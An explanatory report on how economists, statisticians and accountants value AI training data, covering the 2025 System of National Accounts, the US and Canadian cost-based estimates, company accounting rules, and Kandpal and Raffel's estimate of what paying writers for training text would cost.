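# Measuring the economic value of AI training data and using the results in AI governance

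## What is being valued, for whom, and why it is hard

Training data is the text, images, recordings, worked examples and practice tasks from which an AI model learns. Developers copy much of it from the public web for free, license some, and pay people to make the rest. Statisticians, economists, courts and computer scientists have all tried to put a money value on data, for purposes ranging from measuring national output to settling lawsuits, but they have no agreed method.

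Estimates of what data is worth differ widely. *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets for 1997–2024* (Santiago Calderón, 2026), an experimental estimate from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, valued the data that American organisations produce for their own use at $1,966 billion in 2024. HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft for AI training at $5,000 a title, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026). *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models did. These figures are compatible because they measure different things: an asset spread over a whole economy, permission to use one book, and labour that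 nobody billed the developers for. Much of the difficulty is in working out which measure suits a given question.

### What the data consists of, and who handles it

Developers build a language model in stages and use different data at each. In pre-training, the model learns language and general knowledge from trillions of words, mostly text from the public web along with books, academic papers and computer code. Post-training uses smaller, purpose-made datasets, such as expert answers to hard questions, ratings of the model's replies, and practice environments that score the model's attempts at a task. Once the model is in use, its users' conversations and corrections provide more data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that volume drives value in pre-training, while carefully curated post-training datasets command premium prices. They leave open whether this difference is a lasting feature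 of the technology or only reflects how developers work now.

The people who write training text seldom sell it themselves. Kandpal and Raffel knew of no payment to the people who wrote the web text that developers scrape. Publishers and social media platforms do sell text, because they hold rights over much of other people's writing. Platforms usually get those rights through their terms of service, in exchange for a free product, which is how Reddit came to license its users' posts to Google. Other companies, such as Mercor, recruit specialists and pay them by the hour to produce commissioned data, meaning data made to order for AI developers.

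Oderinwale and Kazlauskas reviewed 24 large deals from 2020 to 2025 and found only seven that pay the original creators. In most of the big licences for news and social media text, the writers get nothing. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas overstate the pattern when they describe the other 17 deals as rewarding only intermediaries, since they mark the terms of several as unclear and one is simply a company takeover.

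Buyers and sellers also trade in different units. The same paper proposes five:

| Unit | What it is | How it usually changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The smallest piece of data a model processes, often a fragment of a word | Inside the usage charges for AI services |
| Record | A single observation or labelled example | In bulk, or through labelling platforms |
| Dataset | A curated collection of records | By licence |
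| Corpus | Many datasets combined | As a pre-training collection |
| Stream | A continuous feed, such as new posts or sensor readings | By paid access over time |

AI researchers count tokens, economists talk about datasets, and privacy law deals with records about individuals. Converting a value from one of these units to another is risky because value does not follow volume. In *Measuring the economic value of data*, a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Mitchell, Ker and Lesher (2022) describe two entries in a customer database that take up equal storage space. One holds the contact details of the purchasing manager at the firm's biggest client, and the other holds the fax number of somebody who once declined to buy. They conclude that the value of data depends on the information it contains and the context in which it is used. An average price per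 token for a whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to the value of any one page.

### Value to whom, at what date, and at what margin

*What is the Value of Data?* (Coyle and Manley, 2022), a University of Cambridge review of valuation methods, lists four things a valuer should settle first: what the data is, who is valuing it, when, and for what purpose. Each can change the estimate a lot.

The value of data depends on who is valuing it. To a publisher, an archive is worth what it can earn, minus what the publisher loses by letting others use it, such as readers who switch to a chatbot. To a developer, it is worth the improvement it brings to the developer's products. Economists call both of these private value. Social value counts the benefits to everyone, including those no owner can charge for, minus harms such as lost privacy. Frontier Economics' *The Value of Data Assets* (2021), a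 study for the UK government, covers only private value, and Coyle and Manley find that most empirical work does the same.

The private value of data can exceed its social value, because a company with a monopoly over some data can charge more for what it makes with it, and that extra income comes at its customers' expense. Mitchell and colleagues note that personal data about one individual is often worth almost nothing to an organisation but a great deal to that individual.

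The date of a valuation matters because nobody knows in advance what data will be useful for. Organisations keep data they have no present use for because it might become useful later, and economists call the value of keeping that possibility open its option value. A record of a client that went out of business ten years ago is useless to the sales department, but it may have some value as one entry in a large dataset for training AI. Data also loses value at different rates. Coyle and Manley contrast the data that guides self-driving cars, which goes out of date extremely fast, with maps and other reference data, which may barely lose value at all.

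The total value of training data, meaning what all of it is worth together, can be very different from its marginal value, meaning what one more unit or source adds given everything the developer already holds. Without text there would be no language model, so the whole corpus is in one sense worth as much as the whole enterprise. Yet removing a single newspaper would probably hardly change the model.

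When returns diminish, the last word added to a corpus is worth less than the average word. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that model performance rises as a power of dataset size, with exponents typically between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose the value V of a corpus of N words followed such a curve, V = cNᵃ, where c is a constant and a is the exponent. The last word then adds acNᵃ⁻¹, which is a times the average value per word, V/N. With an exponent of 0.4, the last word is worth 40% of the average, and a developer that paid every author at the last word's rate would pay out 40% of the total value and keep the rest.

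This is only an illustration, because nobody has established how test scores translate into dollars. The curve also treats all words as interchangeable, but a source that covers something no other source covers can add far more than the average. Data can also become more valuable when combined. Coyle and Manley give the example of lenders, who hand their records to credit bureaux and then buy back services built on the pooled data, evidently because the pool is worth more than the separate records.

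### Why data is unlike oil or machinery

Data, unlike oil, is nonrival, meaning that many parties can use it at once without using it up. A publisher can license the same archive to ten developers and still have it, so the price that one buyer pays does not measure the archive's total value. Mitchell and colleagues compare data with a mineral deposit, for which statisticians broadly understand the size, the uses, the price and the years until it runs out. For data, statisticians do not know the uses, the price or how long people will keep using it.

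Nonrivalry has limits in practice. If test questions leak into a training corpus, the test no longer reliably measures a model's ability. Data bought for a competitive edge also gives less of one as more competitors buy it, so exclusive access costs more.

Data is also only partly excludable, because owners can restrict access but copies are easy to make and hard to trace. A private database behind a login is fairly safe. The owner of a public website can ask crawlers to stay out through a file called robots.txt, but Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that developers routinely ignore such requests. Without some power to exclude, there is no market. Frontier Economics argues that if a government opens a dataset to everybody, the competitive advantage that gave the data its price shrinks or disappears, so a valuation based on market prices may show a loss even if many more people benefit.

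In a later review of valuation methods, the OECD concluded that the value of data depends largely on the rules for creating, sharing and using it. If policymakers use an estimate of that value to write the rules, the rules will therefore change the value.

Two developers may value the same text very differently, depending on what data they already hold and what they are building, whereas most buyers will pay about the same for a barrel of graded crude oil. Skill and equipment also affect the value. Coyle and Manley cite research on American manufacturing plants that used predictive analytics. The gains went almost entirely to plants with strong computing resources, educated staff or production lines designed for efficient flow.

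Buyers and sellers of grain and oil constantly disputed quality until inspectors and exchanges imposed grades. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that data could follow the same path, but they identify an obstacle that grain never faced, which they call the verification paradox. A buyer cannot judge data without examining it, and examining it makes copying possible, whereas an inspector who samples wheat does not gain the rest of the harvest. Sellers who refuse inspection cannot prove that their data is good, and buyers who cannot tell good data from bad will offer a price suited to the bad, which drives out the good sellers.

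Open data exchanges therefore have a thin track record. Coyle and Manley describe Microsoft's Azure DataMarket, which opened in 2010 as a general marketplace for datasets and closed in 2017 for lack of customers. Most data sales are private deals between one buyer and one seller.

Even a buyer who has inspected the data may not know whether it is lawful to use, because inspection does not reveal whether every contributor consented or whether the seller holds all the rights it claims. When Kandpal and Raffel wrote, publishers and authors' groups were among the plaintiffs in several lawsuits over training on copyrighted text. Part of any licence fee may therefore be payment for not being sued, which makes the fee a doubtful guide to how useful the text is. Concerns about legal risk and confidentiality also hold sellers back, keeping vast amounts of valuable data on private servers, according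 to *Rethinking AI data from scraping to sustainable and ethical data sharing*, published on the OECD's AI policy site in 2026.

A dataset is easier to compare to a machine than to oil, because datasets and machines both help to produce other things year after year. Unlike a machine, though, a dataset doesn't wear out, although it may go out of date, and its owner often keeps adding to it while it is in use. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of daily temperatures in Paris, a series that gains a little value with each day's reading.

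### Three established approaches, and a newer one

Valuers of most assets use one of three approaches. A house shows how each works (the figures are invented).

The cost approach values a thing at what it cost to produce or would cost to produce again. If a similar plot sells for $120,000 and a builder would charge $240,000 to put up the same house, the property is valued at $360,000. For data, the relevant costs are those of collecting, storing and organising it. Frontier Economics regards the result as a likely lower bound on value, because organisations tend to invest only where they expect to get back more than they spend. This reasoning doesn't apply to data that the law requires some organisations to collect, whether or not doing so is profitable. It also doesn't apply to replacement cost, which is what it would take today to create an equally useful dataset from scratch. Nobody has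 chosen to spend that money, so replacement cost can be far above what anyone would pay.

The market approach estimates value from the prices of similar assets, as when a house is valued from recent sales nearby. Coyle and Manley prefer market prices wherever they exist, but note that they capture only part of the social value. Most data has no market price, because organisations produce it for their own use. A second version of the approach starts from the stock-market value of companies that rely heavily on data. Frontier Economics calls market methods a likely upper bound. That makes sense for the stock-market version, because the value of software and other know-how is hard to separate from the value of the data. But the price in a single deal can be too high or too low, as Frontier Economics acknowledges in its table of limitations.

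The income approach values an asset at the present value of the extra income it brings its holder. If the house would bring in $19,000 a year in rent after expenses, and landlords in the area expect a 5% return, it is worth $19,000 divided by 0.05, or $380,000. The extra income from data is harder to isolate. A retailer that studies its customers' purchases may sell more, but its good locations and competent staff also contribute to sales, so someone has to estimate what it would have earned without the data. Mitchell and colleagues add that many users can exploit the same data in many ways, which makes its potential income close to limitless. They report that statistical offices seldom use the income approach for this reason.

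Competition keeps the three figures for the house within about a tenth of one another. If houses sold for much more than they cost to build, builders would put up more of them, and if rents were high compared with prices, landlords would buy. There is little such competition in data, because nobody can build a second archive of the same newspaper and a rival seller has few published prices to respond to.

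Ker and Mazzini, in work for the OECD summarised by Mitchell and colleagues, found that firms in the United States spent over $36 billion on storing data in 2017, that US businesses compiling and selling databases generated over $60 billion that year, and that "data-driven" companies on US stock exchanges had a combined market value of $5 trillion in 2020. The largest figure is about 140 times the smallest, partly because it measures the value of entire companies and the smallest measures one year's spending. This is a reason to be careful when using any of these numbers outside their original context.

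Comparing valuation methods directly would help, but Frontier Economics knew of no empirical study that had applied different methods to the same data, and found very few organisations that valued their own data. In the journal version of their review, *What is the value of data?*, Coyle and Manley (2024) still saw no consensus on which method suits which data or purpose.

Computer scientists have developed a fourth approach, which measures how much a data source contributes to a model. The simplest version trains the model with and without the source and compares the results. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, refines this by averaging the source's contribution over every order in which the sources could be added. The result is a score based on a test of the model's performance. Coyle and Manley point out that such scores can be used as weights for dividing compensation, but not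 to determine how much compensation there should be.

Policymakers want values for training data for three purposes. Regulators might use them to decide which AI projects deserve scrutiny, and would need the total value of all the data one developer has gathered or bought. Those who want to pay the people behind the data need a way to divide money among a very large number of sources. Forecasters trying to judge when useful data will run short need the marginal value of the next batch at a future date.

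## Adding up costs: data in national accounts and company accounts

Government statisticians usually value data using the cost approach, and new rules in the System of National Accounts (SNA) require them to estimate that value. The SNA is the international standard that most countries follow when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

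### What the 2025 System of National Accounts changed

The previous edition of the SNA, from 2008, treated databases as assets but let statisticians count only the cost of putting data into the database's format, not the cost of collecting the data. According to the 2024 draft of the *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, by the European Union's statistical office (Eurostat) and the International Monetary Fund, the drafters of the 2008 edition thought of data as information that exists before anybody records it, and they did not want to count knowledge in general as capital. If a supermarket paid staff to compile records of its customers' purchases, statisticians therefore treated the wages as a running cost of selling groceries. Santiago Calderón points out that the treatment differed when a firm developed a database for sale or licence.

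The 2025 edition removes this inconsistency for own-account data, meaning data an organisation produces for its own use. Statisticians will capitalise it, recording the spending as investment in a lasting asset and not as a current expense. The supermarket's digital record of a customer buying a pint of milk can then be an asset, provided it brings some economic benefit, though the purchase itself is still not one.

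Capitalising data raises GDP. Suppose the supermarket's customer records cost $1 million to produce. Its measured output used to include only its services as a grocer. It now also includes the $1 million of data, while its purchases from other firms stay the same, so its contribution to GDP rises by $1 million. *Data, Intangible Capital and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), a Statistics Canada research paper, sets out this accounting for intangible assets in general. Statisticians already value government output at cost, so government data adds only its yearly depreciation (its loss of value over time) to GDP. The UN Statistics Division told member countries that only a handful of the changes in the new edition affect GDP, and named data among those that might affect it most.

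Data counts as an asset only if it is in use for more than a year, so a delivery firm's record of where a van is this minute should not count. Records that a business generates but never uses to improve its work do not count either. Cleaning a dataset or adding to it is investment in data, but the cost of drawing conclusions from it belongs to whatever the conclusions help to produce.

Statisticians cannot tell in practice how much of an organisation's spending goes on short-lived data. Guidance from 2010 suggested that, without better information, they should assume that half the spending on databases was investment. Eurostat and the IMF now recommend counting all of it as investment and compensating by assuming a short average life of five years. They accept that this will capitalise some data that is useless within months. They worry that if each country made its own adjustment, on little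 evidence, nobody could compare the results.

The UN Statistics Division's implementation strategy sets out the international target for all countries to adopt the new edition in 2029–2030, and the IMF's *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (2026) repeats it. Countries are publishing trial figures in the meantime, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis did before it capitalised software in 1998 and research and development in 2013.

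### Why statisticians chose the sum of costs

The SNA's preferred measure of value is the price agreed between a buyer and a seller. Most data has no such price because organisations produce it for their own use (own-account data). A 2022 Japanese government survey found that nearly 75% of workers who produced data did so for in-house use. According to the handbook, a 2019 Eurostat survey found that 15.3% of large businesses analysed data, and only 1.3% of those businesses bought it.

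When a price is missing, the SNA allows statisticians to use costs, the price of something similar, or expected future income. Eurostat and the IMF rejected using the prices of similar datasets because datasets differ too much, and future income because nobody can forecast it for all the data in an economy. That left costs, which every country that had produced an estimate by then had used.

Besides wages, statisticians count as costs the goods and services that producers buy, the depreciation of their equipment, taxes on production less subsidies, and a return on the capital they tie up. They include the return because a firm that spends money on data could have earned something by investing it elsewhere. Until 2025 statisticians assumed this return was zero for governments and charities, but the new edition drops that assumption.

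### The American method, step by step

Santiago Calderón's March 2026 paper for the Bureau of Economic Analysis is the most fully documented attempt to put these rules into practice. Its central formula gives the investment C of an industry in one year:

C = α × Σ (τ × W × E)

E is the number of people the industry employs in an occupation, W is their average pay, and τ is the share of their time spent making data assets. The sum runs over all occupations, and α scales the labour cost up to the full cost.

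The bureau first selects occupations whose workers plausibly make lasting data on purpose, using official job descriptions and a government database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. It gives every other occupation a time share of zero. Eurostat and the IMF explain "on purpose" with the example of a cashier. Scanning the shopping creates data, but the cashier's job is to take payment, and the shop gets the same data from online orders without a cashier. The cashier's work therefore does not count, but the work of someone the shop pays specifically to collect information does.

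The bureau bases the time shares on online job advertisements. For each selected occupation, it samples advertisements and calculates the percentage that list at least one skill connected with producing data, such as database management. It rounds the result to the nearest 5%, sets anything below 10% to zero, and caps the rest at 90%. The resulting share is 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators, 40% for data scientists, 30% for accountants and 10% for software developers.

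This is the weakest step, because the bureau assumes that if 40% of the advertisements for an occupation mention a data skill, its workers spend 40% of their time making data. There is no particular reason for the two percentages to match. An employer may ask for a skill that the worker uses one afternoon a month, or leave out routine record-keeping that takes up half the week. An alternative is to ask workers. In the Japanese survey of about 30,000 people in data-related occupations, 28% said that they entered or recorded data, and those who did spent on average a quarter of their working hours on it.

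The bureau then corrects for double counting, because the national accounts already include research as investment, and a scientist who records experimental results is doing research. If an occupation has a time share of 40% based on the advertisements, and a survey of graduates shows that 20% of its members work mainly in research and development, the bureau reduces the share to 40% × (1 − 20%) = 32%. It makes a similar deduction for time that the accounts already count as investment in software.

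Multiplying these shares by pay gives the labour cost of data. The bureau includes employers' contributions on top of wages, and the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their own work. To get from labour cost to full cost, it uses two industries that resemble data production: data processing and hosting, and computer programming. It divides the value of their output by what they pay their workers, averages the ratio over ten years, and applies the result to every industry. This assumes that a dollar of data labour needs as much equipment, electricity and office space in a hospital as in a hosting company.

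To separate growth in the amount of data from growth in its cost, the bureau divides spending by a price index. It builds the index from wages and the prices of other inputs, and lowers it for gains in productivity. The bureau then adds up past investment to get the stock, using the perpetual inventory method. The stock at the end of each year is the previous year's stock, minus depreciation, plus that year's investment. The bureau assumes that data loses a third of its remaining value every year, a rate it derives from an average life of five years and the rate of decline it already uses for software.

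A hypothetical firm employs 100 data scientists who each cost $150,000 a year, or $15 million in total. The bureau's time share for data scientists, corrected for double counting, is 40%, so $6 million of that labour cost counts towards data investment. Multiplying this by an assumed scale-up factor of 2 puts the firm's data investment at $12 million a year.

If the firm starts with no data and counts each year's spending in full in the year it happens, its stock of data is $12 million after one year. It is $20 million after two years, because $8 million of the first year's investment survives, and about $31 million after five. The stock stops growing at $36 million, when the third lost each year equals the new investment. If the firm then dismissed all 100 data scientists, the stock would fall below $18 million within two years, however much the firm was still earning from it.

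### The American results

American organisations invested $205 billion in their own data and databases in 1997 and $875 billion in 2024. In 2017 prices, investment grew from $239 billion to $816 billion. Santiago Calderón estimates that the stock of these assets was worth $1,966 billion in 2024, after depreciation. The largest investors are professional and technical services, government, and finance. In the private sector, investment in data is about as large as investment in software or in research and development.

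Capitalising data adds only 0.07 percentage points to yearly American economic growth between 2002 and 2024, from 2.14% to 2.21%. The effect on the level of GDP is much larger, because growth changes only to the extent that data investment grows faster than the rest of the economy. A rough calculation gives the same answer. Data investment is around 3% of GDP and has grown about 4.5% a year after inflation, some 2.4 points faster than the economy, and 3% of 2.4 points is 0.07.

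Surprisingly, data's share of private investment in intellectual property fell slightly over the period, from about 36% to 32%, while software's share rose. The fall could be real, because software spending grew extremely fast. But each occupation's time share is the same in every year, and the bureau designed its sample of advertisements to match the mix of jobs between 2015 and 2020. If data scientists now spend more of their time making data than they did then, the estimate does not capture the change.

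The bureau's earlier estimates were far lower. In *Valuing the US Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, Santiago Calderón and Dylan Rassier estimated that investment by American businesses rose from $84 billion in 2002 to $186 billion in 2021. The new estimate for 1997 is higher than the old estimate for 2021.

Santiago Calderón lists what changed between the two studies but does not say how much each change contributed. The new method lowers the total by leaving out the use and analysis of data and by correcting more carefully for double counting. It raises the total by, among other things, including government and the self-employed. Government cannot explain most of the gap, since private investment in data alone is on the scale of private research and development, which is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The rest presumably comes from how the two studies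 chose occupations, set time shares and scaled up labour costs. The same agency, using much the same approach, produced totals more than four times apart for dates only three years apart, so it is hard to put much weight on either total. The growth rates are probably more reliable, because an error in a time share that applies equally to every year affects them much less.

### Canada and other countries

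Canada has revised its estimates in the opposite direction. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* (2019) was the first official attempt by any of the countries discussed here. The agency had no information on how much time each occupation spent on data, so it made two sets of assumptions and published a range. *Estimation of Investment in and Stock of Data and Databases* (Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair 2023), also from Statistics Canada, redid the calculation with time shares estimated from job advertisements, following the American method.

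| Data and databases in Canada, 2018 | First method (2019) | Revised method (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, billions of Canadian dollars | 17.5–25.8 | 10.2–17.3 |
| Net stock, billions of Canadian dollars | 123.5–178.0 | 31.0–52.5 |
| Assumed life of data | 25 years | 6 or 7 years (the paper gives both) |

Amegble and colleagues report new figures that are lower than the old ones by between a third and about two-fifths for investment and by 70% to 75% for the stock. They overstate both differences slightly, because the old figures match the totals in the 2019 paper, which are in 2018 prices, while the new ones are in 2012 prices.

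Most of the fall is real, though, and the estimated stock depends heavily on how long data is assumed to last. The 2019 team had chosen 25 years because much data describes people's behaviour and might stay useful for about a generation, but called the assumption tentative. Changing only the assumed life to 25 years, and keeping the same declining-balance rate, would mean that the invented firm's data lost 6.6% of its value a year instead of a third. Its stock would then level off at about $182 million instead of $36 million.

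Statistics Canada first tried collecting job advertisements from a single website, but gave up because the results varied with the jobs listed at the time. It now uses a large databank of advertisements. In an OECD study of Britain, Canada and the United States, Schmidt, Pilgrim and Mourougane (2023) found that much the same occupations were data-intensive in all three countries and that the results were fairly stable between 2012 and 2020. However, Eurostat and the IMF warn that slight changes to the search terms can select considerably different occupations, and so produce a considerably different total.

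The largest recent national figure comes from the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024*, which puts data investment at £287–303 billion, or 11–12% of the value the economy adds in a year. The US figure is around 3% of GDP. The UK is unlikely to be investing four times as large a share of its economy in data as the United States. The UK government presents fixed capital investment, the concept behind the US figure, in a separate section, so its headline total appears to measure something wider.

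Estimates depend heavily on how data is defined. *Data, Intangible Capital and Economic Growth in Canada* counts data science as well as collection and storage, and by that definition data made up about 30% of Canadian businesses' intangible assets in 2019. The new SNA excludes data science. The UK's statistics office leaves data out of its measure of digital infrastructure on the grounds that no UK estimates exist yet, according to The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*.

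### How much AI training data the method picks up

Under the 2025 SNA, the cost of producing a training dataset is classified under data, not under the AI software trained on it, because the owner may reuse the dataset for something else. But data integral to a research project stays in research and development, and the cost of a dataset that serves only to make one AI program and cannot be reused may be included in the cost of that program. An AI developer's spending on data could therefore fall under any of three headings, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Eurostat and the IMF say that the treatment of AI needs more research, particularly on how much AI relies on existing data and how much on data that developers assemble for the purpose.

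The correction for double counting has a similar effect. The bureau deducts researchers' time from data because it already counts that time under research. This is right for GDP as a whole, but many of the people who prepare training data at an AI laboratory probably describe themselves as researchers, so the figure for data is a poor measure of what AI developers spend on it.

A larger problem is that AI developers pay very little for most pre-training text. Suppose two software developers, each costing $200,000 a year, spend a year collecting a trillion words from the web. With the bureau's 10% time share for software developers and a scale-up factor of 2, the corpus would enter the accounts at $80,000. Kandpal and Raffel's estimates imply that paying people to write the same words would cost vastly more, but no employer's payroll includes that cost.

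It does not show up on the writers' side either. Households can in theory produce data, but Eurostat and the IMF exclude nearly all videos, photos, blogs and other self-published material, because the people who make it are not recording observations in the sense the SNA requires. Novels and films count as a separate kind of asset, "artistic originals", but newspapers and magazines do not under the OECD criteria that the Canadian researchers apply. So a newspaper's back issues, which an AI developer might pay a good deal for, could count as neither data nor artistic originals unless somebody organises them into a database, and then the accounts would show only the cost of organising them.

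If a developer licenses an archive without exclusive rights and uses it for more than a year, its payment counts as investment in a copy. An exclusive purchase adds nothing to the national total when buyer and seller are in the same country and the same sector, because one side gains the asset and the other loses it. Statisticians have few records of either kind of purchase. Eurostat and the IMF advise using information on sales mainly to divide the total between industries, and adding to the total only for copies and for trade with other countries.

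The method can miss commissioned data, which should be easy to measure because people receive wages for making it. It assigns time shares by occupation, and doctors are not on the American list, so it counts none of the time a doctor spends in the evenings writing model answers for an AI developer. A worker abroad who rates a chatbot's replies is not on an American payroll. The payment is an import, and statisticians would have to find it within a broad category of computer services that does not currently list data separately.

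Machine-generated data is even harder to value this way. The scale-up factor multiplies labour cost, so a dataset that takes no labour is valued at zero, however much computing power went into it. Statistics Canada noticed this problem in 2019 with sensors that record and store observations automatically, and gave it as one reason why its total looked small next to the volume of data in existence. Synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models, has the same problem because its main cost is computing rather than labour.

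Even where payroll captures the cost of data accurately, it does not measure whether the data was useful. Statistics Canada gives the example of an invented company that holds customer data at $5 million on its balance sheet. Another company then builds a shopping app that needs this customer history and pays $200 million for the data. The perpetual inventory method would have missed the increase, because the data itself had not changed and the method would have kept writing down the $5 million. Capturing the increase requires income methods, which look at what data brings in, for example through better forecasts.

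Defenders of the sum-of-costs method argue that wages and headcounts are observable, that statistical offices already value in-house software and research the same way, and that every country can do the calculation from surveys it already runs. They do not claim that the method measures how useful data is. To keep estimates comparable between countries, Eurostat and the IMF publish a default list of occupations and time shares for countries without their own evidence, and they advise against mixing part of that list with part of a national one.

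This is a reasonable case for the national accounts, where the purpose is to treat similar spending alike. So far, though, countries' figures are not very comparable. Amegble and colleagues put data and databases at roughly 3% of all Canadian capital investment in 2021. In the United States, data has made up between 11.5% and 16% of private investment outside housing. The Canadian total includes housing, but that would explain the gap only if housing made up about three-quarters of Canadian investment. More likely, the Canadian estimate is lower because it left out software developers, engineers and researchers and made a deduction for short-lived data. *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025), a conference presentation, describes work to test the international recommendations, which may bring the two countries' estimates closer together. If every country adopts the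 default list, the estimates will be comparable, but any error in the list will affect them all.

### Data in company accounts

Statisticians have to rely on occupations because few companies report what they spend on data. Statistics Canada found that very few firms show data on their balance sheets. Most either leave it out or include it in goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets.

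Companies usually cannot record data they make themselves as an asset, mainly because of IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets. Under IAS 38, a company may record an intangible asset only if it can identify the asset separately, controls it, expects future benefits from it and can measure its cost reliably. Data that a company buys usually meets these conditions and is recorded at the purchase price. Data that it makes itself usually fails the cost condition, because most of it is a by-product of running the business. A supermarket, for example, cannot easily separate its spending on tills, wages and computer systems into the cost of producing sales records and the cost of selling groceries.

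IAS 38 also forbids companies to record as assets certain things they have created themselves, including brands, newspaper titles and customer lists, because the cost of creating them cannot be separated from the cost of building the business as a whole. A customer list is effectively a dataset. Companies can record development spending as an asset once a project is technically feasible and likely to bring economic benefits, and some purpose-made datasets might qualify, but research spending never does.

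As a result, a company that bought its data can show an asset on its balance sheet, while one that collected identical data itself has recorded only expenses. The rules are sensibly meant to stop managers from inflating profits by relabelling ordinary costs as investment, but they also make spending on data harder for statisticians to measure. Eurostat and the IMF observe that a business that doesn't separate this spending in its own books is unlikely to be able to report it accurately in a survey.

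China has gone further than the international standard-setters. In 2023 its Ministry of Finance issued interim provisions on how companies account for "data resources", which took effect on 1 January 2024. A company can record data it uses in its own business as an intangible asset and data it holds for sale as inventory. Either way, the data has to meet the tests for that type of asset in the existing Chinese standards, and the company has to show it on a separate line of the balance sheet.

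Under the Chinese rules, however, the balance sheet does not show what data is worth, because companies enter data at cost, as in the national accounts. They also cannot capitalise spending they had already expensed before 2024. A company that spent ten years building a dataset and finished in 2023 may therefore show nothing for it, while a competitor that started in 2024 can show all its spending that meets the tests.

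## What a training corpus would cost to produce

National accounts and company accounts record what organisations spent on data, which is almost nothing for text copied from the web. Replacement cost is instead what it would cost to produce equally useful data again. Kandpal and Raffel estimated this cost for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and concluded that paying the writers should be the most expensive part of building a language model.

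### Thirty words a minute at $3.85 an hour

Most developers disclose how much text they used but not what it was, so Kandpal and Raffel priced the text by length, regardless of quality. They estimated the cost of paying people to write the same number of coherent words, which requires assuming a writing speed and a wage.

They assumed a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which is slow for typing but leaves no time for research, editing or deciding what to write. At that speed, they remark, their own paper would have taken about two hours. They assumed a wage of $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. Published rates for labelling data ran from about $1 to $50 an hour, so their wage is near the bottom of what developers might have to pay.

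The cost per word is the hourly wage divided by the words written in an hour:

$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) = $0.00214

Producing a training corpus would cost about a fifth of a cent a word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post would cost $4, a 70,000-word novel $150 and a 300,000-word textbook $642. The training text for several recent models in the study would cost more than $10 billion.

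Kandpal and Raffel compared these sums with the cost of training each model, using a method from earlier work by Cottier and colleagues. That method adds up the depreciated price of the chips, the electricity and, for a few models, the engineers' pay. For every model, they estimated that the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training. They give a range of 10 to 1,000 times, with OpenAI's GPT-4 at 300, though their estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. The ratio depends on the cost of computing as much as on the cost of writing, so it rises when a developer finds a cheaper way to train, even if the text stays the same.

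The comparison is also getting out of date, because spending on computing has grown faster at some companies than training datasets have. Kandpal and Raffel report that the datasets were growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate of $3.85 an hour, a year of spending at that quarter's pace would pay for about 19 trillion words. Anthropic's total covers much more than one training run, including experiments and serving customers, so it does not refute the 2025 ratio. But it does make the claim that writing would cost more than everything else combined less certain, at least at that hourly rate.

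### Britannica and the invented archive

Kandpal and Raffel tested their rate on the Encyclopaedia Britannica, whose 40 million words would cost $85,560 by their method. The publisher invested $32 million in the 15th edition, not counting printing. That is 80 cents a word, or 374 times their estimate. The edition came out in 1974, so if the $32 million has not been adjusted for inflation, the true gap is several times wider.

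A hypothetical newspaper archive shows how such gaps arise. It holds 200,000 articles averaging 800 words, or 160 million words. Retyping it at 30 words a minute would take about 89,000 hours, which at $3.85 an hour comes to $342,000, or $1.71 an article. But if a journalist who costs the newsroom $50 an hour spends six hours on each article, each article costs $300 and the archive costs $60 million.

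| Assumption (archive and newsroom figures invented) | Cost per article | Cost of the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and Raffel's speed and wage | $1.71 | $342,000 |
| Their speed, $50 an hour | $22 | $4.4 million |
| Six hours an article, their wage | $23 | $4.6 million |
| Six hours an article, $50 an hour | $300 | $60 million |
| Britannica's 80 cents a word | $640 | $128 million |

The second figure for the archive is 175 times the first, because the higher wage and slower speed each multiply the cost by about 13. More research would do little to narrow the gap, because the first figure is the cost of typing 160 million coherent words, while the second is the cost of sending people to court hearings, calling officials back and checking what they said.

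The job a developer would need to pay for depends on what the model learns from the archive. Cheap prose might be enough if the model mostly learns how English sentences are put together, but somebody has to do the reporting if it learns what happened in the town. Kandpal and Raffel's simplification leaves out both this question and the quality of the text, and here the answer changes the cost estimate by a factor of 175.

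### From cost to value

Kandpal and Raffel say that their estimate is far too low. They wanted a conclusion that would hold under any more realistic choice of speed or wage, and they note that recent models increasingly learn from educational, high-quality text, for which the Britannica figure may be more accurate. They set out to measure labour, and do not claim that a developer would pay this much for the text or that the text earns this much. The estimate is a reasonable measure of how much unpaid work goes into a language model.

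Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is less cautious about quantity. They define replacement cost as the cost of an equally *useful* dataset, but they calculate the cost of one of equal *size*. A developer that had to pay by the word would buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite research which found that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, and other work in which developers filtered a corpus down to a small, good subset and still trained capable models. If four passes over a corpus were as useful as one pass over a corpus four times as large, the cost of the text would fall by three-quarters. A developer facing a ratio of 300 would still face a ratio of 75, but the saving would matter for models near the bottom of the range, and filtering could reduce the cost further. Kandpal and Raffel call for research into "price-optimal" models, which would split a fixed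 budget between text and computing.

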